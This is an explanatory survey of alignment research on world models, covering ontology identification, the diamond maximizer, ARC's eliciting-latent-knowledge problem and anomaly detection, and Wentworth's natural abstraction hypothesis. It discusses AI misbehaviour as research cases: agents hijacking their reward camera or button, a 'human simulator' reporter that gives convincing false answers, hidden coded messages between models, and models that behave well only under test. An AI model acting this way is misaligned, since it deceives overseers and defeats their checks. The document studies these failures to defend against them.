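# World models in alignment theory: ontology identification, eliciting latent knowledge and natural abstractions

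## World models and the problem of finding human concepts in them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Part of this work concerns a system's *world model*, the part of the system that represents its environment and how it will change, and that it uses to predict its observations. Present-day systems learn these models from data, and nobody labels the quantities inside. For a goal to refer to something in the world, such as a diamond or a patient's health, someone has to establish which quantities in the model, if any, represent it. Alignment researchers call this task *ontology identification*. Two later lines of research approach it differently. The Alignment Research Center's problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a model to report the information in its world model. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis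 is that many kinds of mind come to use roughly the same concepts.

### Basic terms

An example from *Environmental goals*, an article on the former online encyclopedia Arbital, will help define the terms. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment.) Someone wants an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI gets a video feed of the room. An observer watches the plate as well, and rewards the AI by pressing a button if an apricot seems to be there.

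The pixels and the button signal are the AI's observations. The apricot is not among them. In the AI's world model it can appear only as a *latent variable*, a quantity that the AI does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A *Bayes net* is a diagram of such variables, with arrows that state which depend on which and probabilities attached to the arrows. A small one for this room has an arrow from "what is on the plate" to "camera picture", another from "lamp" to "camera picture", and the same two arrows into "button", since the observer needs light as well. The diagram amounts to a formula for the probability of any complete state of affairs:

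P(plate, lamp, picture, button) = P(plate) · P(lamp) · P(picture | plate, lamp) · P(button | plate, lamp)

Suppose the lamp is on, and before looking the AI gives a real apricot a probability of 30%, a wax one 2% and an empty plate 68%. The camera shows a round orange shape 95% of the time for either kind of apricot and 1% of the time for an empty plate. When the shape appears, the probability of a real apricot rises to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.019 + 0.0068), or about 92%. The odds of real against wax stay at 15 to 1 because both are equally likely to produce the shape, so the observation is evidence about the latent variable but doesn't determine its value.

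An *ontology* is the set of variables and kinds of thing that a mind uses to model the world. Computer scientists use the word in a related sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* describes a field in which people write down shared meanings for the symbols that machines exchange. In alignment, the machine learns the ontology, which may not resemble anything a person would write. An AI could predict the camera's images well with several hundred variables for patches of surface and none for "apricot".

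The term "ontology identification" has several meanings. On Arbital, it means tying a goal to a world model whose future form nobody knows. The Alignment Research Center later used it more narrowly, to mean translating a trained model's variables into human terms so that the model can answer questions. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that the term covers many problems of unequal difficulty, some concerning the level of detail in a model and others the context in which a goal applies.

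### The argument for looking

The case for treating this as a serious problem runs through four claims, and each has its critics.

People's goals mostly concern things in the world, not sensor readings. Someone who asked for an apricot would not be content with a picture of one. De Blanc (2011) makes the same point about machines in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*: a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that the builders want. But sensor readings have a major advantage as a goal because they stay the same when the world model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes the numbers on its reward channel and never has to find anything inside its model. Arbital acknowledges that rewarding a button press teaches exactly the right behavior as long as a real apricot is the only way to get the button pressed. This fails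 once the AI can make a convincing fake, or take over the button or the wire behind it, so the argument for using sensor readings as a goal is good for weak agents but gets worse as they improve.

The next claim is that a capable AI chooses among plans by predicting their results with its own world model. That model must leave things out because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, an agent that is part of the world needs a model small enough to fit inside it. The process that built the model will have determined what it omits. A critic can reply that some systems do not plan. A reinforcement learner, trained by trial and error, may repeat what earned reward before, in which case it has no model to search. Whether a system has a world model is an empirical question, and experiments have found at least partial ones in some trained networks. Prediction is also more useful than habit to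 an agent that has to act well in situations unlike its training.

Third, the variables in the AI's model may not match ours, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they do. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) compares this to the difficulty of judging from behavior alone whether a dog loves its owner, or even has a representation of a human being. Reading the concepts off a system's internals might settle such questions, though the same work allows that this idea could prove incoherent, too hard to engineer, or easy for an uncooperative system to defeat. The main objection to the worry about mismatched concepts is that a system trained on human writing should be expected to pick up human concepts, and Wentworth's hypothesis extends this to minds in general. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) replies that human text contains no examples of superintelligent AI, so a language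 model that reinforcement learning has pushed to that level must extrapolate, and may not do so as people would wish. Both sides have little evidence, and *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) complains that even the mathematical work on shared concepts has too few worked examples.

If the first three claims hold, somebody must find the match between the two sets of variables. A commenter on Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* denies that this follows. The commenter argues that the mechanism by which the AI first learned what a "programmer" is can keep working after the AI changes its model of physics, and that its beliefs about what the word refers to will change along with its other beliefs. On this view, the problem appears only when programmers write the definition of their goal directly into the AI's model, which nobody should do. The commenter was responding to a thought experiment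 in which the programmers do this.

### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given a computer of practically unlimited power. Diamond is easier to define than human values, which are complicated and hard to write down. The Arbital definition counts carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, scores a whole history of the universe by the total time that such atoms spend bonded this way. If programmers cannot write even this program, the complexity of human values is not the only obstacle to alignment.

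According to Arbital, the designers of an agent meant to produce diamonds may not know what the universe ultimately consists of. Even if they know what diamonds are, they may not know where to find them in the agent's model. AIXI is a clear example of the second problem. Its hypotheses can be any computer programs that output predicted sensor data. One of those programs might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the Earth, but there is no general rule for working out the number of diamonds from its memory.

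Suppose the programmers know atomic theory but not nuclear physics, and restrict the agent's hypotheses to simulations of classical atoms. Each atom is a token in memory, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, and carbon tokens have type 6. The utility function counts the carbon tokens whose list consists of exactly four other carbon tokens. The agent, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, starts with a probability for each simulated universe, updates those probabilities on its sensor data, and takes the action with the highest expected number of diamond atoms. In a universe of classical atoms, this ought to produce diamonds.

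Then the agent's experiments turn up nuclei and quantum effects. A human chemist would conclude that carbon atoms had turned out to be nuclei with six protons and their electrons, and go on making diamonds. No line of the program does the same. Imagine first that the agent is free to adopt a quantum model. The new model contains fields and no tokens of type 6, so the utility function returns zero for it, whatever the agent does. The agent ranks an action *a* by its expected utility,

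EU(a) = Σ P(h) · U(h, a), summed over the hypotheses h,

and a hypothesis that contributes the same zero to every action cannot affect the ranking. If quantum hypotheses hold 99.9999% of the probability, the remaining 0.0001% decides everything the agent does.

AIXI-atomic itself, which can consider only classical universes, reaches the same result in a different way. The simplest classical explanation of the new data is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then picks actions to make diamond in the universe outside that computer. Arbital leaves open what such an agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

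The same problem can arise without new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, thinking in terms of wings when it designs aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found a deeper theory of matter, and a utility function tied to the old representation would then fail just as it would after a discovery in physics.

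Rewarding pictures of diamonds does not help, because it gives the agent no rule for finding diamonds in the new model. It replaces the goal with one about the webcam, which the agent can meet by taking control of the webcam and feeding it pictures. The apricot case shows why more training of the same kind would not remove the fault. In the toy version in *Environmental goals*, E₁ equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate, and R is the reward. During training, limits on the agent's actions hold certain other variables at zero; these can stand for wax fruit and interference with the button. Under those limits R = E₁, so every training example fits "make R equal 1" exactly as well as "make E₁ equal 1". When the limits are removed, some easier action yields R = 1 with no apricot. Trainers can add another signal, Q, that reports tampering, but a realistic version of the problem must let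 the agent eventually interfere with Q too.

Arbital sketches several remedies. Programmers could confine the agent to hypotheses in a language they can read, such as Bayes nets that unfold over time, with explicit causes and categories. But the simplest net that fits the data might just simulate another program that nobody can read. Programmers could also write a search that looks for diamond by its structure (things made of six each of three kinds of part, with each thing joined to four others of its kind in a tetrahedron) and rerun it whenever the model changes. This requires a good guess about how the model will represent structure.

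Programmers could also define diamonds as the causes of a set of labelled pictures. But a picture has many causes, and this definition doesn't specify which one is meant. A picture of an apricot, for example, is caused by the light, the fruit and the tree it grew on. Arbital attributes a stranger problem to Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center. A distant superintelligence could run enough simulations of the AI to make itself the most probable cause of the AI's sensor data. Alternatively, the AI could ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but it would still need to be able to identify them. If its definition of "programmer" mentions carbon atoms, a change in its world model that stops it from identifying diamonds will also stop it from identifying its programmers.

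Even a rule that found the right nuclei would leave some decisions open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the most common form of carbon, and it counts toward the diamond goal only because the definition allows "any number of neutrons". Nobody has written such a clause for the concept of a person. Someone who learns that human minds consist of parts, many of which chimpanzees share, must decide how much chimpanzees matter, which is as much a moral question as one of translation.

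The commenter is right that nobody should build a goal out of tokens of type 6, and says everyone agrees. The remaining problem is how a *learned* concept attaches to a new model. If the AI learned "apricot" from pictures and button presses, several variables in a richer model may fit that training equally well, and one that includes wax fruit would be the least serious mistake. The commenter concedes that getting agents to pursue things in the world is a real problem, but objects to using diamonds to pose it.

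### De Blanc's map between models

Four years before the diamond problem, de Blanc, writing at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worked out a procedure for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then determines the probability of each sensor reading. Such a model consists of a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and one sensor matrix A. The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, have the same actions and the same possible sensor readings.

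The utility function U assigns a number to each state of O₀. To use it in O₁, de Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over states of O₀. The utility of a state in O₁ is then the average of the O₀ utilities, weighted by those probabilities, so the new utility function is U∘φ.

The whole difficulty lies in choosing φ. The names of the states cannot guide the choice, since a learned model has none worth trusting, so φ has to come from structure alone. If the two models are the same up to renaming, φ should be the renaming, and if they are nearly the same it should be nearly that. De Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, take an action there and translate the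 result back. The outcome should resemble what the new model predicts directly. The same must hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree on sensor readings. The measure of disagreement, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. The procedure picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

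Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula as printed in the paper has an extra factor in both sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes disagree; the version here follows the paper's prose.)

There is one worked example. An agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. The search got stuck at several different local optima, and the best of ten runs gave these results:

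| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square it maps to under φ | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Utility carried across | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of coming back to itself after translation both ways | 1 | 0.715 | 0.276 | 0.715 | 1 |

The agent keeps its goal and walks to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc's observation that translating there and back changes almost nothing holds for the end squares but not for the middle one, which comes back as itself less often than as either neighbor (0.360 and 0.355). If the original goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would have given a utility of 1 to the second square of the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle one, which the agent's designers never considered.

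The goal in the example was also easy to transfer, because the sensors detect the right end directly. An agent that sought the "right end" reading would have done as well. A harder test would use a goal that depends on a difference the sensors cannot detect, such as that between fruit and wax. Structure alone cannot distinguish two things that play the same part in a model. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally infeasible for large models. It also does not cover continuous models or new sensors. Still, it is a definite rule that gives a definite answer, and the diamond problem never received such an answer on Arbital.

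### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent translates between two models of its own. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) instead considers an AI that is supposed to serve a human's values but has a different and better model of the world than the human does. Vanessa Kosoy's review of the post notes the similarity to de Blanc's work.

Wentworth treats the human as an ideal reasoner whose world model is a causal Bayes net over variables X, and who chooses the action *a* that maximizes E[u(X) | do(a)], the action's expected utility under that model. Most of the variables in X are latent. People care about trees, cars and other people, but infer all of these from light and sound. They also care how these things really are, not just how they estimate them to be. Human values are therefore functions of variables in human models, and some of those variables may not refer to anything.

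Suppose a person values the happiness of ghosts, and wants ghosts to be happy rather than just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, the person's utility function has an input that corresponds to nothing in the world or in an AI's model. Trees, by contrast, are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells an observer about others, so even an alien with a very different model could come to recognize them. Wentworth's problem is to say which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond to a given latent variable, and what "correspond" means. Without an answer, the AI will predict badly if it plans with the human's model, and if it plans with its own, the thing it is meant to maximize may be undefined. Watching the human's behavior does not solve the problem, because behavior depends only on the human's estimates.

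Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) changes the ghost example to block the answer that, if there are no ghosts, there are no unhappy ones and the AI can ignore the issue. In the new version, a whole community gives the happiness of ancestral ghosts as its reason for honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives. A member who learns that there are no ghosts might keep the rules and drop the explanation, abandon every value that rested on it, or try to work out which values would have stood without it. A map between models does not determine which response is right, and members may not trust their own first reaction and would want help thinking it through.

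For this reason Demski doubts that translation is quite the right frame. In Demski's example, people talk about depression as one hidden cause, but many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce one another. An AI that models all the links between those conditions may have no variable for depression. Even the best available translation might then be poor, and the AI should hold back, but a rule of "use the best match" would have it use that translation anyway. Demski would instead start from the human's own standards for what tracks the truth, and require the AI's estimate of how depressed someone is to meet them. Patients already trust a good psychiatrist's judgment above their own in this way. The AI should not simply aim to agree with the patient's estimate, since it could do that by convincing the patient that the depression had gone. But patients can check a psychiatrist's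 training and record, and Demski's test is only as good as people's grounds for trusting an AI's estimates in the same way.

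## Eliciting latent knowledge: training a model to report what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for cases in which nobody can check the answers. Demski's patients, by contrast, can at least check a psychiatrist's record.

### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Unlike the diamond maximizer, it raises no puzzle about what a diamond is. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's *predictor* is a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. A planner tests many sequences on the predictor. Another model, trained on human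 judgments, rates the forecasts, and the planner carries out the sequence with the highest rating.

A powerful planner will consider plans too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The forecast video would look perfect, so the planner may choose that plan. More cameras would help, but ARC did not want safety to depend on the owner's sensors being too good for the owner's own AI to fool.

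The predictor must have represented the screen in some form, or it could not have forecast the video. ARC therefore adds a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people fully understand and have labeled, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and attempts only clumsy tampering. The trainers hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in harder cases.

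### Two reporters with the same score

Suppose the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net with variables z, and a human has a different net with variables h. Call the video so far v₁, the actions a, and the forecast video v₂. Two reporters could then come out of the training:

- Direct translator: infer z from v₁ and a, compute h = f(z), and read the answer from h.
- Human simulator: take v₁, a and v₂, infer h as the human would, and read the answer from h.

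The function f translates values in the predictor's net into values in the human's net. The predictor might have one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". f searches the points for the diamond and picks the human's value that covers its location. The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, without this translation.

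| What happens | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | It is there | No | Yes |

Only the first two cases can appear in the training data with reliable labels. In both, a viewer's belief is true, so the reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, the error that training reduces. If the labels contain human mistakes, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them.

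Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this. They call an answer honest if the AI's own model makes it the most probable one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable AIs may produce a simulator. Real training, however, favors some models over others that score equally well, often the simpler ones. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behavior alone, but not methods that examine a model's internals or use what training favors. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables, so the difficulty they prove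 exists even when no translation between the two is needed.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC treats the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it produces a bad reporter. The builder must then show that this world makes no sense, or propose something else. To win, the breaker needs a case where the question is about something concrete, the reporter's answer is clearly wrong and the predictor knows it is wrong, but does not have to show that the case is likely. Real networks are messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why a predictor that works like a Bayes net should make a reporter give false answers, so a good method should work on one.

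They demand a solution for the worst case because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to find another. They can also reject many methods on paper in the time it would take to build one. They require the method to use only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system, since otherwise developers would be tempted to skip it. This standard is so strict that a method could fail it and still work on every system that anyone ever builds.

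Ontology identification, in ARC's narrower sense, is the special case of ELK in which the predictor's knowledge takes the form of a probabilistic model. ELK in general also covers predictors that contain learned optimizers, which are parts that search for ways to reach some goal. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

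In the older problem, an agent's goal had to survive changes in its own ontology. Christiano and colleagues consider this mostly a difference of framing from their own problem, and regard Wentworth's pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification. A larger difference is that they want correct answers only in clear cases. Suppose people blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests catch the flu at a party, the reporter may say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern that people explain this way. It should not say so if someone poisoned all ten guests. Christiano and colleagues hope that clear cases are enough, because an AI that reliably keeps people safe gives people time to settle the harder questions themselves.

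### Better training data

The first way to improve the data is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But the breaker can propose a better simulator that still reasons in the human's net but checks all hundred flaws. This simulator matches the translator on every training case but fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

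Perhaps people could learn about transistors first. AI assistants could speed up science, and the operator could then use everything they discovered. ARC grants, generously, that such assistants would be safe and honest. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with less computation than science would need. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Within ARC's limit on computation, human understanding could therefore fall behind the predictor's, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed human would again pass every test.

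Imitative generalization tries to close this gap by having an algorithm search for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people, with AI help, predict the videos best. The search penalizes changes that people find improbable. People then adopt the new net and use it to label the data. The counterexample is ontology mismatch, in which the best net for prediction may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted that net could describe the pixels but not say whether anything had been stolen.

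People could still study the new net directly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe, along with a program that shows us walking around in it. The right match between the code and everyday objects might be obvious once somebody found it. But ARC wants a procedure that recognizes the right match for any net, and without one the original problem remains unsolved.

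### Penalties on bad reporters

If the data cannot separate the two reporters, training might still favor one if trainers minimize the reporter's error plus a penalty based on its form. Both reporters have the same error, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total.

Penalizing complexity favors the translator over the human simulator only if the translator is simpler. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary, but that dictionary may grow with the predictor. In an invented example, the simulator takes 10 million bits to write down regardless of the predictor, and the translator takes one bit for every ten variables in the predictor.

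| Variables in the predictor | Length of the human simulator | Length of the direct translator | Reporter that the penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 million bits | 1 million bits | Direct translator |
| 50 million | 10 million bits | 5 million bits | Direct translator |
| 1 billion | 10 million bits | 100 million bits | Human simulator |

A heavier penalty would not change the last row, but the result depends on how fast the dictionary grows. If the dictionary levelled off at 5 million bits, the penalty would select the translator at every size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that replaces solid objects with molecules, then atoms, then fields, so that each layer makes it harder to count the people in a room. They admit that physics has a limited number of such layers, but expect other kinds of mismatch to have a similar effect.

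A penalty on computation time is more promising. The simulator must run inference through the human's net to answer even a simple question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The penalty fails if the training cases require only easy inference, because the simulator's computation time is then fixed again, and a translator that must consult a net of 10¹³ variables takes longer. Very hard cases do not necessarily help, since both reporters may fail on a problem such as decrypting a message. ARC left open whether a clever dataset could contain problems that take the simulator a long time but are still easy for a translator.

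ARC could penalize reporters for using "downstream" variables, meaning those the predictor computes late. This would favor the translator over the simulator when a thief hides the theft behind a screen that later rips. The translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the simulator needs the end of the video to determine whether a viewer would notice. In the counterexample, the thief first tampers with the camera so well that no viewer will ever suspect anything, and then decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can now compute what viewers will believe before it computes whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that says "Yes" as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so therefore finishes earlier than an honest one.

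All these penalties make it harder for a bad reporter to do well in training, though none meets ARC's standard. If Christiano and colleagues had to protect a real system without a solution, they would train many reporters on different data and with different penalties, and distrust any plan that even one of them flagged. A human simulator is unlikely to report a theft that no person would suspect, so even a single alarm would be worth taking seriously.

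### Whether honesty comes by default

Optimists reply that the plain training method may work. The predictor already represents what is going on, and translating that representation into words may be the most natural way to answer a question. Christiano and colleagues themselves find this plausible. Machine learning has also often succeeded where worst-case theory offers no guarantee, because the real world is more regular than the worst case. Other optimists accept that ELK will be a problem for superintelligent systems but expect weaker AIs, trained on tasks that people can check in small pieces, to solve it first.

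ARC answers that nobody knows whether the default will hold as predictors grow. People can recognize only some of what goes on inside large language models, and the rest could become stranger as the models improve. Failure would also be hard to notice, because a human simulator gives the answers that people find convincing. Theory can help experimenters decide what to look for, and it can help optimists of the second kind judge how far to trust the weaker AIs. These points don't make a human simulator the more likely outcome. ARC hasn't estimated how often training would produce one, and it expects ordinary training to find the honest reporter in toy versions of the vault.

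### From the prize to mechanistic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and ARC then came up with new ones.

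Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's activations (the numbers it computes internally). A translator's answers should be more useful than a simulator's because only the translator's contain information about hidden thefts. But a dishonest reporter could pass information to the second AI in a code, hidden in its choice of words or in made-up answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

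Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change gradually. The thief might put up the screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The tenth attempt differs little from the ninth, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC replied that a small change inside the predictor can correspond to a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its memory but reverses the meaning.

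Later that year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stopped looking for a dictionary. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation of the steady image might be that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to a steady image, the method tests whether the same explanation applies. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between frames, the explanation fails, since the image is now steady only because the thief built the fake to match. The detector can flag this without a concept of "diamond" or "theft". But it needs training cases free of hidden tampering, and a harmless plan that works in an unusual way could also set it off.

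This approach requires a definition of "explanation", a way to find explanations, and a way to test whether an explanation covers a new case. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding explanations the main technical risk, because ARC had no simple argument that it could be done. Others have since built anomaly detectors for language models, but Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found none that worked across all models and tasks.

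*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes another use the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had for explanations, which was to estimate how often a model will do something rare and dangerous. This is now ARC's main line of work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account, says that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

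The current aim is to predict a network's behavior from its weights, the numbers set during training, without assuming that its untested behavior resembles its tested behavior. The same account gives an example from arithmetic. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. In an invented sample of 1,000 numbers, 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. An estimate by sampling treats the remaining numbers as similar and gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two scores should balance, so it uses the sample only for the numbers checked and takes the rest to average zero. This gives 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero, and the true average is also very close to zero. The difference matters for safety because a model could behave well whenever it is tested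 and badly elsewhere, and sampling would miss the bad behavior.

ARC has a method that beats sampling, on average, for simple networks with random weights. A trained network is far from random, so ARC plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. ARC would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and train the model to reduce that chance. The staff member concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of using structure in this way.

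### Christiano's two estimates

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced a return to the organization as executive director and described its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second, which Christiano gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior was.

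Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including those trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The 50% estimate was about whether a solution exists and the 10% estimate is about whether one organization will finish a particular program in time, so the drop doesn't imply a loss of confidence. Christiano also presents the program as a backup in case existing methods break down, and puts the chance of that happening before broadly superhuman AI at only 20–30%.

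David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, is more doubtful. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi complains that it was always unclear what would count as explaining a model's behavior well enough. A language model that reads "Barack" will usually continue with "Obama". The reason lies outside the network, in American politics, so an explanation of the network has to accept this pattern as a plain fact about the data. But if the explanation can also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as a plain fact, it is useless for safety. According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that people may learn about the data from samples because nature has not been optimized to fool them, whereas the model may have been. That gives a principle for deciding which facts an explanation can take as given, but ARC has done little concrete work on applying it.

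### The Scientist AI proposal

Another approach is to build a predictor that separates whether a statement is true from what people say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Scientist AI" that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its training data record most texts as claims, in the form "author A wrote X". The statement "X is true" is a separate latent variable, which the predictor uses to explain why people wrote what they did. A user can ask whether the diamond is in the room, and can ask separately what a viewer would say. A second component, the Explainer, proposes the statements an answer depends on, and the predictor assigns a probability to each.

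Bengio and colleagues say that this solves ELK only in part. It reaches the beliefs that the system can put into words, and the network may hold others that it cannot. They argue that their safety case does not need a full solution, and prove, under stated assumptions, that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which few would do by chance.

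ARC's human simulator casts doubt on this last step. It too is wrong in a coordinated way, about every theft that people would miss. It needs no plan for this, because it simply answers as a person would. Bengio and colleagues rely on the training to make "X is true" mean more than "people would accept X", and they say that experiments still have to confirm the premises behind this. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems of this kind.

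## The natural abstraction hypothesis: whether world models converge

ARC wanted a method that would work even if a predictor's variables looked nothing like human concepts. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect an easier problem. If it is right, a capable AI's world model should already contain something close to "diamond" and "person", and the remaining work is to find it. The hypothesis combines three claims:

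- A few variables can summarize everything about a system that matters to things far away from it.
- Many different minds learn the same summaries.
- Those summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought.

Even if good summaries of the world exist, different minds might use different ones, or AIs might converge on summaries that people never use.

Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which is some evidence for convergence. A one-megabyte picture contains 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, and five examples are far too few to learn an arbitrary way of sorting them into dogs and everything else. The baby must already have a short list of things the word could mean. But the baby and the adult who teaches it have the same kind of brain, so this is weak evidence about AI.

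### The ideal gas and the Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's standard example, set out in *The Plan* (2025), is a box of gas. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision makes the error ten times larger, an observer who starts out knowing a molecule's velocity to twenty decimal places knows almost nothing about it after twenty collisions, which take a few billionths of a second in ordinary air. Collisions cannot change some quantities, such as the total energy and the number of molecules. These quantities and the volume of the box soon become the only information useful for predicting the gas.

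This argument applies to any observer. A superintelligence might know more decimal places, but each extra one would extend its forecast by only one collision. In *The Plan* (2023), an earlier version of the same document, Wentworth quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who distinguishes superintelligence from omniscience. Any observer that isn't omniscient has to rely on the energy, as humans do.

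Wentworth's Telephone Theorem generalizes the example. Take a chain X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information I(X₀; Xₜ) is the number of bits that Xₜ reveals about X₀. Passing a message along cannot add information about where it started, so

I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The amount of information about X₀ never rises from one step to the next and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, each step keeps nearly all the information about X₀ that the previous one had, so information that travels far must be nearly conserved. If people in a line pass on a yes or a no, and each gets it wrong 10% of the time, the message carries 0.53 bits about the original answer after one step and 0.008 after ten. If they pass on a written note instead, the full bit arrives however long the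 line is.

### Natural latents

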